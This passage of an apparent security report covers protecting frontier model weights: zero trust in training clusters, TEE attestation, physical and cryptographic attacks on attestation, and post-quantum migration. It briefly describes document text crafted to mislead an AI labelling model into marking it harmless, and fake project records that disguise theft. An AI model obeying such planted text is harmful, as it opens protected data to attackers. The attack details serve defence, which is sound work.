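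Short-lived credentials make the cluster depend on the system that renews them. If credentials last one hour and the policy engine fails for two hours, every job loses access to its storage and thousands of accelerators may stand idle. The laboratory could let running jobs keep their existing permissions during an outage and refuse to start new ones. An attacker who already controlled a job could then extend its access by disabling the engine, so this grace period should be short and should never apply to human users.

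Small network segments limit what a compromised job can reach. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport terminal, where everyone who has passed security can mix freely. One dangerous passenger can do more harm in a larger terminal. The laboratory can put each training run in its own segment and place an enforcement point in front of the checkpoint store. But if that point grants access to the whole store, a job admitted to read one checkpoint can also reach the others.

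Finally, the laboratory has to guard the management network separately, because anyone who controls the machines from there can change the software that enforces the other rules.

A laboratory can introduce these changes gradually. Google first ran its rules in a logging mode, which recorded forbidden traffic but let it through. It began blocking only for users and devices whose traffic had complied more than 99.99% of the time over 30 days. A training run may need a stricter test. If its jobs make a million requests a day, an error rate of 0.01% would mean 100 mistaken refusals a day, and one at the wrong moment could stop the run.

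### Traffic that nobody can inspect

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a single-owner, single-user data centre that trains frontier models. It finds that the standards were not designed for this work. They concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between accelerators over a very fast internal network called a fabric, which lacks points where a security device could inspect or block that traffic.

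Fabrics are fast partly because they bypass the places where inspection usually happens. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), a network card can write directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system, so a firewall running on the operating system can't inspect the data.

A separate inspection device would struggle to keep up with the traffic between accelerators. Suppose the laboratory trains on 10,000 accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit link. At full speed, they would exchange 500,000 GB every second, more than 600 times what the laboratory sends to the public in a day. Even if the device kept up, it might not be able to tell theft from training, because the traffic consists of long lists of numbers and accelerators in a training job are supposed to send one another pieces of the model.

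Kindervag's rule to inspect and log all traffic therefore fails inside the fabric. The NIST design has the same problem, because it assumes an organisation can observe all the traffic on its network even if it can't read every message.

An enforcement point can still check the checkpoint request, because checkpoints may travel by a different route from training traffic. The AI company Imbue reports that in its cluster, training traffic ran over InfiniBand, a common type of fabric, while datasets and checkpoints moved over a separate Ethernet network. An enforcement point on the Ethernet side would not slow the exchange between accelerators. But this depends on how the laboratory builds its cluster. Guo and Tomlinson list checkpointing among the reasons AI data centres have moved towards RDMA. A laboratory that moves its checkpoints onto the fabric for speed may lose its best place to check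 who is reading them.

Zero trust can protect the edges of a training job, but the job itself remains a trusted area. The laboratory can verify each machine before it joins, stop separate jobs from reaching each other, and check everything that goes to or from storage. Once training starts, an attacker who controls one machine in the job is inside a trusted area that may contain thousands of accelerators.

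### The management network

The foundation calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier" because a breach there can spread beyond one server to the whole cluster. An attacker who controls the management network can reach each server through its baseboard management controller.

NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist*, for clusters built from its recent racks, lists separate management, InfiniBand and Ethernet networks. This separation is useful, but one item is to confirm that the controllers' networks are accessible from the head nodes, the machines from which administrators run the cluster. Administrators need this access, though it also gives anyone who takes over a head node a route to all the controllers.

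The controllers' own login checks can fail. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller software to its catalogue of exploited flaws. The flaw let a remote attacker skip authentication. Strong passwords would not have prevented this, but an enforcement point in front of the controller could have kept unauthorised people from reaching the login page.

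The foundation recommends treating the management network as "Tier 0", a label for the systems that control all the others. At the laboratory, administrators would reach this network only from dedicated machines, with a new security check for each session. Controllers would have no direct connection to one another. Staff could be tempted to bypass these rules in an emergency, so the laboratory should prepare a secure way to get access in advance.

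The foundation also suggests adapting existing standards to AI clusters instead of writing new ones. NIST has since done part of this work. In May 2026, according to Cybersecurity News, it published a version of its control catalogue that tailors 60 controls to high-performance computing, including systems that support AI.

### The cost in speed

Much of the case against checking everything in an AI cluster concerns speed, but measurements are hard to find. The foundation's summary says that ordinary monitoring "may be infeasible" at AI speeds but gives no figure for the slowdown. Guo and Tomlinson want automatic logging wherever data moves, without reducing the cluster's throughput, but they don't estimate its overhead. Ward says that Google's staff had effectively the same experience inside and outside the office, apart from possible differences in delay. That is encouraging for office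 work but is little evidence of how checks would affect training.

The laboratory should check jobs when they start, when they renew their credentials and when they use storage, but it should not check messages between accelerators. Suppose one decision takes 10 milliseconds. That would add an unnoticeable 0.05% to a checkpoint read that lasts 20 seconds, whereas a two-microsecond message between accelerators would take about 5,000 times as long. These timings are invented, but no plausible improvement in the policy engine would make the check fast enough for such messages.

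False alarms also cost money. If 10,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, stopping a training run for six hours to investigate one suspicious machine wastes $120,000. The foundation notes that such losses complicate decisions about containing an attack. Someone should decide before training begins which alarms justify stopping it, because during an incident the staff responsible for the schedule will have a strong reason to wait.

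### Google's Beyond Zero

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes that Google's own system should next authorise each action on each resource, for example whether a particular agent may read a particular document for a particular task. In the older design, a person admitted to an application can often do a great deal there. Valente and Zalewski argue that AI agents act too fast and too often for people to review their actions afterwards, and that an agent frequently has all the permissions of the person it works for.

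AI models prepare much of the evidence in advance. They go through personnel records, project assignments and documents to work out who each person is, what they are working on and how sensitive each file is. When someone attempts an action, fixed rules set a minimum standard, called the "floor". A reasoning engine then compares the action with this evidence and with recent behaviour, and allows it, denies it or issues a challenge. A challenge might ask the person to explain the request, touch a security key, take a photo of themselves or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system can remove some or all of the account's access.

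In the paper's main example, SalesGenie, an agent meant to read sales reports, tries to open a secret strategy document. The older system allows it because the agent and its user both have valid credentials. The new system detects that the user works only on financial-services accounts in the Northeast and has no assignment that requires the document. It requires the user to confirm that the request was intentional and to get approval from the team that owns the document. When the user fails these challenges and a slower analysis detects signs of theft, the system contains the account.

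This example shows why access to an application is too broad a permission. It is weaker evidence for AI judgement than it seems, because the challenges came from a fixed rule that highly confidential data requires a matching work assignment. The AI only labelled the document and found the assignment. A company with accurate labels and assignments could enforce the same rule with ordinary software, although keeping millions of labels accurate by hand would be very difficult.

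In a related proposal, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes control over the data an agent can reach from control over what it does, and moves the enforcement point to the moment the agent uses a tool. The laboratory could adopt checks on tool use now. An agent trying to delete a training job would then have to pass a check on that deletion, even if it had permission to use the scheduler.

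Valente and Zalewski call their proposal a vision and publish no results for detection, false alarms or delay. They write that Google has to authorise tens of millions of simultaneous machine actions every second, but say the new architecture mediates thousands of decisions per second. The two figures may count different things, since the system prepares much of its reasoning in advance, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

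False challenges could be a serious problem even at the laboratory's size. Suppose its 300 specialists and their agents take a million actions a day, and the engine wrongly challenges one in a thousand. The specialists would receive 1,000 unnecessary challenges a day, more than three each, and would soon learn to approve them without reading. If the engine wrongly challenged one in 100,000, they would receive ten a day, which is manageable. Google presumably has data on how often false challenges occur, and that would be the most useful result to publish.

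AI judgement also gives attackers something new to manipulate. A document could contain text that leads the labelling model to mark it as harmless, and a false project record could make a theft look like assigned work. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that attackers might trick automated security agents into granting access.

The fixed floor limits this risk as long as the AI can only add restrictions. Valente and Zalewski describe the dynamic controls mainly as adding restrictions, but they also imagine the engine dropping a security-key check when a user seems to be following a normal routine. An intruder who had studied that routine would then face fewer checks. When protecting its weights, the laboratory should let AI refuse or challenge a request but never waive a fixed rule.

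### Criticisms of zero trust

A system that approves every connection is an obvious target. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the policy administrator could open resources that the rules should protect, and that a person with permission to edit the rules could open them by mistake. An attacker could also use the stored rules to identify which accounts are worth attacking. If the policy engine becomes unreachable, the whole organisation may stop working. Rose and colleagues recommend running copies in several places, monitoring the components closely, and logging and auditing every change to the rules.

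Zero trust concentrates this danger but didn't create it, since perimeters have similar targets, such as administrators' passwords and the firewall's settings. The laboratory can reduce the damage by giving the weight enclave a separate policy engine, so that someone who captures the office engine can't use it to open the checkpoints. Two people should have to approve any change to the enclave's rules. The egress limit should work independently of both engines, since it may be the only control left if an attacker captures the enclave's engine too.

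Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials, laptops and work assignments are genuine. Rose and colleagues concede that a malicious employee may still reach whatever their account allows. In the Cummings case, zero trust would probably have ended the thefts when he left in 2000, because his account would have been closed and his accomplices' laptop would not have been an approved device. It would have helped less while he was employed, because reading clients' passwords was part of his job.

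Monitoring for unusual behaviour works better against someone who steals thousands of credit reports than against someone who steals a checkpoint. Stealing the reports takes many requests, and the total eventually looks unusual. A single checkpoint contains the entire model, and a specialist may have a good reason to read one. Against this insider, the laboratory has to protect the weights after approving access, by keeping them in the enclave and making them easier to use than to copy.

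Some critics argue that zero trust only makes perimeters smaller, and this is largely true. Rose and colleagues observe that most definitions still describe zero trust in relation to perimeters, and they ask designers to make the trusted area behind each enforcement point as small as possible. The name is therefore an overstatement, particularly in a training cluster, where the smallest practical area may hold thousands of accelerators. Smaller perimeters are still a large improvement. An intruder in the old network could look for a route to the model checkpoints from any of 2,000 employees' laptops, whereas one in a divided network has to start with the right person or job and pass another check at each step.

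Zero trust also offers little protection against the public. Its rules depend on knowing who is making a request and the state of their device, and Rose and colleagues say the rules don't directly apply to anonymous users. The laboratory can require its customers to sign in, but it can't inspect their computers.

At the six cloud sites, the laboratory can place an enforcement point in front of each copy of the weights and apply the same rules as in its own buildings. Each cloud company provides different tools, so the laboratory has to test the rules separately with each one. The rules also depend on reports from machines that another company owns, so they are only as reliable as those reports.

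## Running models on hardware that others control

At six of the laboratory's ten sites, a cloud company owns the machines that run the model. The laboratory protects the 1,000 GB file of weights with ordinary encryption before sending it, so the cloud company can store the file without learning anything from it. But the weights must be decrypted when a server loads the model, because accelerators need the unencrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but it is not yet practical at this scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

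Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system. The hardware disables debugging tools inside the TEE and can sign a statement identifying the software it contains. Designers assume that an attacker controls the rest of the machine. Manufacturers often call a TEE an enclave, but it is part of a single machine, unlike a weight enclave, which is part of a network.

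### Two separate aims

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between using a TEE to keep users' questions and answers private and using it to keep the model's weights and architecture private. A system can do either without the other. The two aims need separate designs because the secrets belong to different people and reach the TEE by different routes.

To protect users, the customer's own software checks the TEE's attestation and then encrypts the question so that only the TEE can read it, not the cloud company or the laboratory. To protect the model, the laboratory checks the attestation and then releases the key that decrypts the weights. A simpler system protects only the model. It decrypts customers' questions as they enter the cloud company's systems, so the cloud company can read the questions but not the weights.

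The laboratory mainly wants to protect the model. The filters and logs at its gateway work only if the gateway can read the text. If customers get full privacy by encrypting their questions all the way to the TEE, the filters have to run inside the TEE, and the laboratory loses much of the evidence it uses to detect distillation. It could offer full privacy to customers it has vetted and keep ordinary logging for everyone else.

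### From an encrypted file to a running model

A server at one of the cloud sites gets the weights as follows:

1. Before the server is sold, the manufacturer gives its processor a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. This is the hardware root of trust.
2. When the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next piece before running it. The chip combines these hashes in a protected register.
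3. A loading program starts inside the TEE and fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary cloud storage.
4. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the temporary public key and the measurements from the start-up.
5. The laboratory's key service checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the measurements match software the laboratory has approved.
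6. The key service encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that TEE can open it.
7. The TEE decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators.
8. The accelerators encrypt what they send one another while they work.

In the second step, the register changes by the rule

R′ = H(R ‖ H(c))

where R is the old value, c is the next piece of software, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values together. Each value depends on everything before it. Malware that starts late can add to the register, but it can't work backwards to the value that a clean machine would have had.

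The seventh step is harder than it looks because accelerators are separate from the host processor. Some accelerators have their own TEE. In the strictest design, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the host passes along data it can't read. More commonly, the host decrypts the weights in its own TEE and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so protecting the weights depends on both TEEs being secure. An accelerator without these features can still be attached to the host's TEE, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't completely secure.

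The paper also doesn't cover the links between accelerators. The laboratory can't ignore these links, because its model doesn't fit on one chip. An NVIDIA H200 has 141 GB of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least eight H200s, which constantly pass pieces of the calculation to each other. That is why the SL5 draft requires encryption on these links.

### Where to keep the key

Encrypting the model replaces a 1,000 GB secret with a key that is typically 32 bytes long. An attacker who already has the encrypted file needs only that key, which is too small for an egress limit to stop.

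The most convenient place for the key is the cloud company's own key management service, which can often check attestation documents automatically. But someone who takes over the laboratory's administrator account there can edit the access policy to give themselves permission, then decrypt the weights without using a TEE. A dishonest cloud company might do the same. The laboratory could remove this risk by running the key service on its own machines, but it would then have to build the service securely, including the code that checks attestation documents, which is easy to get wrong.

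The third possibility is to generate the key inside a TEE and never let it leave. RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. This approach is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key is lost when the machine restarts. It also makes the protection depend even more on the hardware.

The laboratory should probably start with a key service in its own building that serves its six cloud sites. The service can log every key release and stay disconnected except when a server needs the key, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "controlled availability". If each site runs 40 copies of the model and each copy restarts once a week, the service handles about 34 requests a day, and a person can check each one against the list of planned restarts.

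None of this protects the weights if an unencrypted copy survives elsewhere. The weights are normally unencrypted when training ends, so the laboratory has to encrypt copies for the cloud sites and control what happens to the original. Destroying the original is safest, but the laboratory then depends on its encrypted copies and their keys.

### What a measurement proves

A matching measurement shows that the TEE is running exactly the software the laboratory approved, but not that the software is free of flaws. A flawed loading program could leak the weights through its one permitted connection and still pass attestation every time, so the egress limit has to stay.

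Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small, general-purpose loading program with no secrets of its own, whose source code all the parties can inspect. Whoever compiles the program could still add something that isn't in the source code. The preferred solution is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. The laboratory and the cloud company each compile the program and compare the results. The tools used to build the program also need protection. A 2016 security talk showed that developers were downloading tools for building Intel enclaves over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them.

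Firmware needs the same care, because an intruder who alters it can keep access to a server even after the operating system is completely reinstalled. Firmware is the software stored on a circuit board or chip that runs before and beneath the operating system. A server contains a good deal of it, including the code on the baseboard management controller. Measured boot detects altered firmware, provided that the first measurement comes from hardware the intruder can't change and that the altered part is among those measured.

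Cloud companies sometimes add a layer called a paravisor between the customer's software and the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which examines attestation on Intel's TDX technology, treats parts of this layer and its firmware as untrusted because their source code may not be open. A customer can verify that such a component hasn't changed without knowing what it does.

Signature checks don't catch old firmware, because its signature is genuine. Intel's attestation format therefore includes a security version number, and the key service can refuse any machine below the version that fixed a known flaw. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* shows how much there is to check. For a single server model, it lists the processor's microcode, its isolation mode, its start-up settings, a minimum firmware version, and the firmware and security mode of all eight accelerators,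 and it names who must supply the evidence for each.

### The cost in speed

Attestation is quick. In tests for *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting a protected virtual machine together with an NVIDIA H200 took 1.16 seconds on average, though the test system saved some time by having Intel's certificates already stored locally. Loading the laboratory's model over a 400-gigabit link takes 20 seconds, so attestation adds about 6% to the loading time and no further delay until the next restart.

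Encryption during inference matters more because it runs continuously. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024) compared language models with the protection on and off. The slowdown stayed below 7% for most typical requests and came almost entirely from moving data between the host processor and the accelerator. It nearly vanished for larger models and longer texts, which require more arithmetic for each byte moved. If the laboratory lost the full 7% of throughput, it would need about 7.5% more accelerators to serve the same customers.

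That is a good result for a model that fits on one accelerator. It is unclear how far it carries over to the laboratory's model, which needs eight or more chips to exchange encrypted data at every step. NVIDIA markets its newer Blackwell chips as running at nearly full speed with these links encrypted, but the laboratory should measure this with its own model before ordering thousands of them. The laboratory may also have few tested designs to choose from. The server in NVIDIA's template holds eight accelerators but runs in a single-GPU mode, which wouldn't suit a 1,000 GB model.

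### Private clouds for users' data

The best-known systems of this kind protect users' data. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle. The phone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log, where outside researchers can examine it. Apple promises that the servers keep no personal data after answering, that its staff can't look inside a running server, and that an attacker can't steer a particular user's requests to a specific server. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, makes a similar promise for requests that run on Google's TPUs. The phone checks the servers by attestation, and Google says that even its own engineers can't read the data.

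These are serious guarantees, and Apple's public log is better than asking customers to trust an audit they can't see. But Apple and Google own the buildings, the machines and the software they deploy there. Neither system shows that a company can hide a model's weights from the data centre's owner, which is what the laboratory needs to do.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM came from a team led by KU Leuven, and WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue. The attacks targeted the main commercial TEEs: Intel's SGX, which isolates a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate a whole virtual machine.

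| Attack | Type of memory | What it broke | Cost of equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Secrecy of data in SGX, and attestation on SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Secrecy of an SGX attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in current servers | Secrecy of attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and of keys inside SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Both companies had published these limits beforehand. They gave up some protection against tampering so that server processors could encrypt very large memories at high speed. The limits are still a problem for customers who bought the technology to protect themselves from the machine's owner.

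TEE.fail matters most here because it also undermined attestation for NVIDIA accelerators without breaking into one. The accelerators rely on a TEE in the host processor, so a forged attestation from the host is enough to mislead anyone verifying them. Thiergart and colleagues identify this weakness in their SL5 draft. Memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host processor's TEE, and commercial threat models exclude physical attack.

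The price of the equipment understates the difficulty of an attack. The researchers worked on machines they controlled, whereas an attacker would have to reach the right server, open it and avoid notice. But technicians who replace failed parts already have a reason to open servers every day. If the cloud company itself wanted the weights, as in the scenario that Anthropic's critics described, access wouldn't be an obstacle.

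Confidential computing therefore protects the laboratory well against a curious administrator, another customer on the same hardware or an intruder who has taken over the operating system. Its protection against a technician who has an hour alone at the server depends on cameras, escorts and locked racks. The cloud company controls these safeguards, so they don't help if it is the attacker.

### A genuine chip in the wrong place

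An attestation document proves that some genuine chip is running approved software, but not where the chip is. An attacker could buy the same model of server, extract its attestation key at leisure in a workshop, and use that key to sign attestations for a machine with no protection. The key service would receive a valid signature made with a real Intel processor's key.

Related attacks need no stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection, so that the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the attack. The attack affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

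*Proof of Cloud* proposes adding evidence about the surrounding data centre to Intel's own checks. The laboratory can use a simpler method because it rents a known set of servers and doesn't need to trust every Intel processor. It can record the identity of each chip when the server is installed, accept attestations only from chips on that list, and require requests to arrive over a private link from the right site. An extracted key is then useful only if it came from one of these servers. If a server is sent away for repair, the laboratory should remove its chips from the list until someone has inspected it.

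### Hardware for hostile owners

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect themselves even when an attacker controls the host. Such a chip would check code signatures, have its own root of trust, and control which memory the host may access. It would also encrypt its links to other accelerators and resist physical tampering around its cores and memory. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, already removes the need to trust the host processor. It also has the accelerator attest to the sequence of tasks it runs, which makes it harder for an attacker to leak data by combining permitted operations.

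Commercial chips don't yet offer all of this, and features of this kind take years to develop. A laboratory that wants them has to persuade the manufacturer to include them while the chip is still being designed. The laboratories buy enough accelerators to have some influence, but each has a reason to let another do the persuading.

The secure weight module, a tamper-proof unit that might one day replace an isolated building, goes further. Hardware security modules already protect encryption keys this way, but that is much easier because a key is tiny and the module can perform the few operations that need it. A weight module would have to protect a terabyte of weights that accelerators read continuously. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked ordinary confidential computing fourth in importance and the module eighth, which makes sense because nobody can buy the module yet.

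The Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed record of the custody of a model's weights, is also at an early stage. Its demonstration used synthetic evidence, which can show that the record-keeping is consistent but not that real chips would supply reliable evidence. If the manifest accepted a forged attestation, it would record the weights as safe even if they weren't.

### Everything rests on signatures

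The key service verifies the server only through a signature, which it traces through certificates to the manufacturer. Signatures also protect firmware updates and approved code. An attacker who can forge them can get the laboratory to release the key even if the TEE's isolation works perfectly.

A digital signature uses two related keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the result with the public one. In elliptic-curve signatures, the public key is a point on a curve, calculated as

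Q = kG

where G is a fixed starting point that everyone knows and k is the private key. Going from k to Q is quick. Recovering k from Q should be hopeless, and on a 256-bit curve the best published general method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. There is no proof that a much faster method doesn't exist. Cryptographers have known for decades that a large quantum computer would provide one, and NIST has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rest on different mathematics.

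On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged the owners of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It attributed the urgency partly to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, according to the announcement quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The same day, eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

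Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained where the discoveries came from. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had independently found flaws in cryptographic methods that much of the Internet relies on. The companies have withheld the researchers' methods. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so no software patch can remove them, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both moved the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

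### Which cryptography is weak

Nobody outside has published what the models found, so engineers have been reading the NSA's advice for clues. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, one of the most widely used, are probably broken or much weaker than believed. The NSA asks organisations to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA, an older system based on multiplying large primes. It accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys, or P-384, as a stopgap.

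Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure that the advice points to a new attack. The NSA had already recommended P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so he would expect the advice to include them either way.

That is a fair objection to reading much into the list, but it doesn't explain the exception the NSA made. The advice allows 2,048-bit RSA on old equipment but not P-256, which is stronger by NIST's published estimates (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*). Browser makers have made the same distinction. Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 (Petersson, 2026, *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*), but it will still trust their 2,048-bit RSA keys (Garrett, 2026). The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has also heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken, though he doesn't know the details.

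P-256 is probably weaker than people thought, but no one knows by how much. Petersson cites an outside analysis speculating that an attack might take between 2⁶⁴ and 2⁸⁵ steps. A rich attacker could contemplate a computation of 2⁶⁴ steps, though it would be very large, while 2⁸⁵ would still be out of reach for almost everybody. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes a possible "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets, and few targets are more valuable than a leading AI model.

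### What attestation uses

Intel's documentation lists the signature on a TDX attestation as P-256, the curve under most suspicion. Many of the newest confidential servers use TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP attestations use P-384, which the NSA accepts for now.

If a P-256 key can be broken at some expense, an attacker who has a copy of the encrypted weights could work out the private key of one of the laboratory's TDX servers, forge an attestation from a nonexistent TEE, and use it to request the weights' decryption key from the key service. The attacker wouldn't have to open the server, because it presents a certificate containing the necessary public key to anyone who requests an attestation. Breaking a manufacturer's certificate key would be worse, because the attacker could then certify any number of nonexistent processors. Chrome's policy makes the same distinction by dropping P-256 for certificate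 authorities but not yet for individual sites.

Garrett estimates that physically extracting a key from a TPM, a small security chip found in most computers, costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in hardware is still safer than a strong one on a disk. The same reasoning suggests that, for someone already inside the data centre, TEE.fail may remain a cheaper way to forge a TDX attestation than breaking P-256. But a mathematical attack can be carried out remotely without leaving a trace on the machine, so the laboratory's locks and escorts don't protect against it.

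An attacker could also steal the key to the weights, which travels over the network in the sixth step above, protected by a temporary public key. If that exchange uses a weak curve, an attacker who records it today can decrypt it later. Changing the key afterwards won't help if the attacker also kept the old encrypted file.

### Whether chips in service can change

The chips mostly can't be changed as quickly as software. Savage (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, warned in a June talk, *Q-Day survival guide*, that owners would have to replace all current confidential-computing hardware within two to four years. In detail, the warning covers only what can't be updated in software or firmware, such as certificates burned into a TPM. Two of Intel's SGX enclaves take part in TDX attestation, so Intel may be able to change some of the process with an update, but it has published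 no timetable for post-quantum roots of trust.

| Part of the system | Signatures or key exchange today | Can it change in service? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network connections | Often a 256-bit curve | Yes, in software |
| Intel TDX attestation | P-256 | Unclear; perhaps only in part |
| AMD SEV-SNP attestation | P-384 | Unclear; AMD has published no timetable |
| Most TPMs more than a couple of years old | 2,048-bit RSA or P-256 | They can switch to RSA, which is much slower at signing |
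| Staff security keys such as the YubiKey 5 | Commonly P-256 | No, their firmware is fixed |

According to Savage, Intel said in a keynote that everything it sells would be fully post-quantum by 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that post-quantum cryptography is part of Intel's move from SGX to TDX. The TPM specification now includes post-quantum algorithms, but in June its reference code was unfinished and manufacturing was still to come. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) describes a definition of a PQC-ready TPM that buyers can hold suppliers to.

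Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish by mid-2027, but Intel's target could fall eighteen months or more after that. The laboratories don't explain in their statement how they will handle attestation on processors they can't update. They may replace some machines early, move the most sensitive work to other machines, or supplement the old signatures with additional checks.

The replacement signatures also have drawbacks. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) recommends hash-based signatures for checking software integrity because they rely only on hash functions, not on a structured mathematical problem. Some of these schemes require the signer to track which one-time keys it has used and never reuse one. That suits a manufacturer who signs a few firmware releases a year, but it is risky for a chip that signs attestations all day. ML-DSA, the general-purpose standard, doesn't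 require this tracking, but a careless implementation can leak its key through timing or power use. This is a concern for attestation chips because the attacker may own the building where they operate.

### What the laboratory should change first

The laboratory should begin with its network connections, including the one that carries the key to the weights. Valsorda recommends hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with the post-quantum standard ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. The software is already widely available. The NSA previously opposed hybrids for national security systems, and Valsorda takes its new willingness to allow them as a sign of its urgency.

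Attestation will take longer to upgrade, and a partial upgrade can make it seem secure when it isn't. Valsorda says that authentication in general is secure only once no vulnerable anchor remains. If the key service accepts both P-256 and newer signatures, a forger will send it a P-256 signature. The laboratory therefore has to stop accepting P-256 signatures, which it can't do at a site until every server there supports something better.

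In the meantime, the key service can require a second proof that doesn't depend on elliptic curves. Staff could install a different secret in each server during a supervised visit, and the server would have to use it whenever it requested the key. This would need symmetric cryptography, which the NSA's list doesn't cover. A forged TDX signature alone would then not be enough to get the key, though a technician who extracted the secret from the server could still defeat the check. The list of planned restarts also constrains a forger, who has to request the key when a real server is due to need it.

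The 300 specialists' security keys are a smaller problem. Petersson still considers a YubiKey one of the best defences against stolen passwords, and a thief who could break P-256 would have better targets. The laboratory can replace the keys when post-quantum ones become available, starting with those held by the people who can approve changes to the key service.

When it buys new servers, the laboratory should ask whether the next change of cryptographic algorithm will require new chips. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude models found weaknesses in some candidates for post-quantum cryptography and in reduced versions of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. No system in use was compromised, but the next model may break a candidate that human experts consider sound. In *NSA urges faster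 move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) therefore treats the ability to change algorithms as a better test of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

The public model can stay at the six cloud sites with these precautions. For the next model, the laboratory should require both servers whose attestation doesn't depend on P-256 and its own guards or seals at the racks. A site that can offer neither should keep serving the older model.

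## Granting narrow permissions with capabilities

Attestation identifies the machine behind a request, and zero trust also identifies the person or job. Identity isn't enough when one program works for many people, because the program's identity stays the same whoever it is working for. An alternative is to give the program a separate token for each task. (These tokens are credentials, not the tokens of text that a model reads.) The service that holds a file then checks what the token permits and needs to know much less about the sender.

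### Capabilities and access lists

Dennis and Van Horn introduced the word "capability" in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). Computers had begun to run several people's programs at once, and a faulty program could damage someone else's data. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, every computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to a single object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. The computation refers to an object by the position of its capability in the list, and a reference to anything that isn't on the list fails.

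Three operations make capabilities useful:

- Delegation means passing a capability to another program.
- Attenuation means narrowing a capability, for instance from reading and writing to reading only.
- Revocation means taking access back.

The 1966 design had all three. An instruction called "grant" passed a capability to a subordinate computation, with the same rights as the giver or fewer, and "ungrant" erased it. Dennis and Van Horn mainly wanted this for debugging, so that a programmer could run a suspect program without exposing everything else to it.

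Most computers use access lists instead. Each file's access list names the accounts that may use it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued that access lists and capabilities are less alike than they seem. Both can be read from a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where an access list is a column and a program's capabilities are a row. But under an access list, a program names only the file, and the operating system checks whether the program's account may open it. The program never specifies which of its permissions it is using. They called this ambient authority and compared it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it, so a program can't request a file without selecting a permission.

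### The compiler that destroyed the billing records

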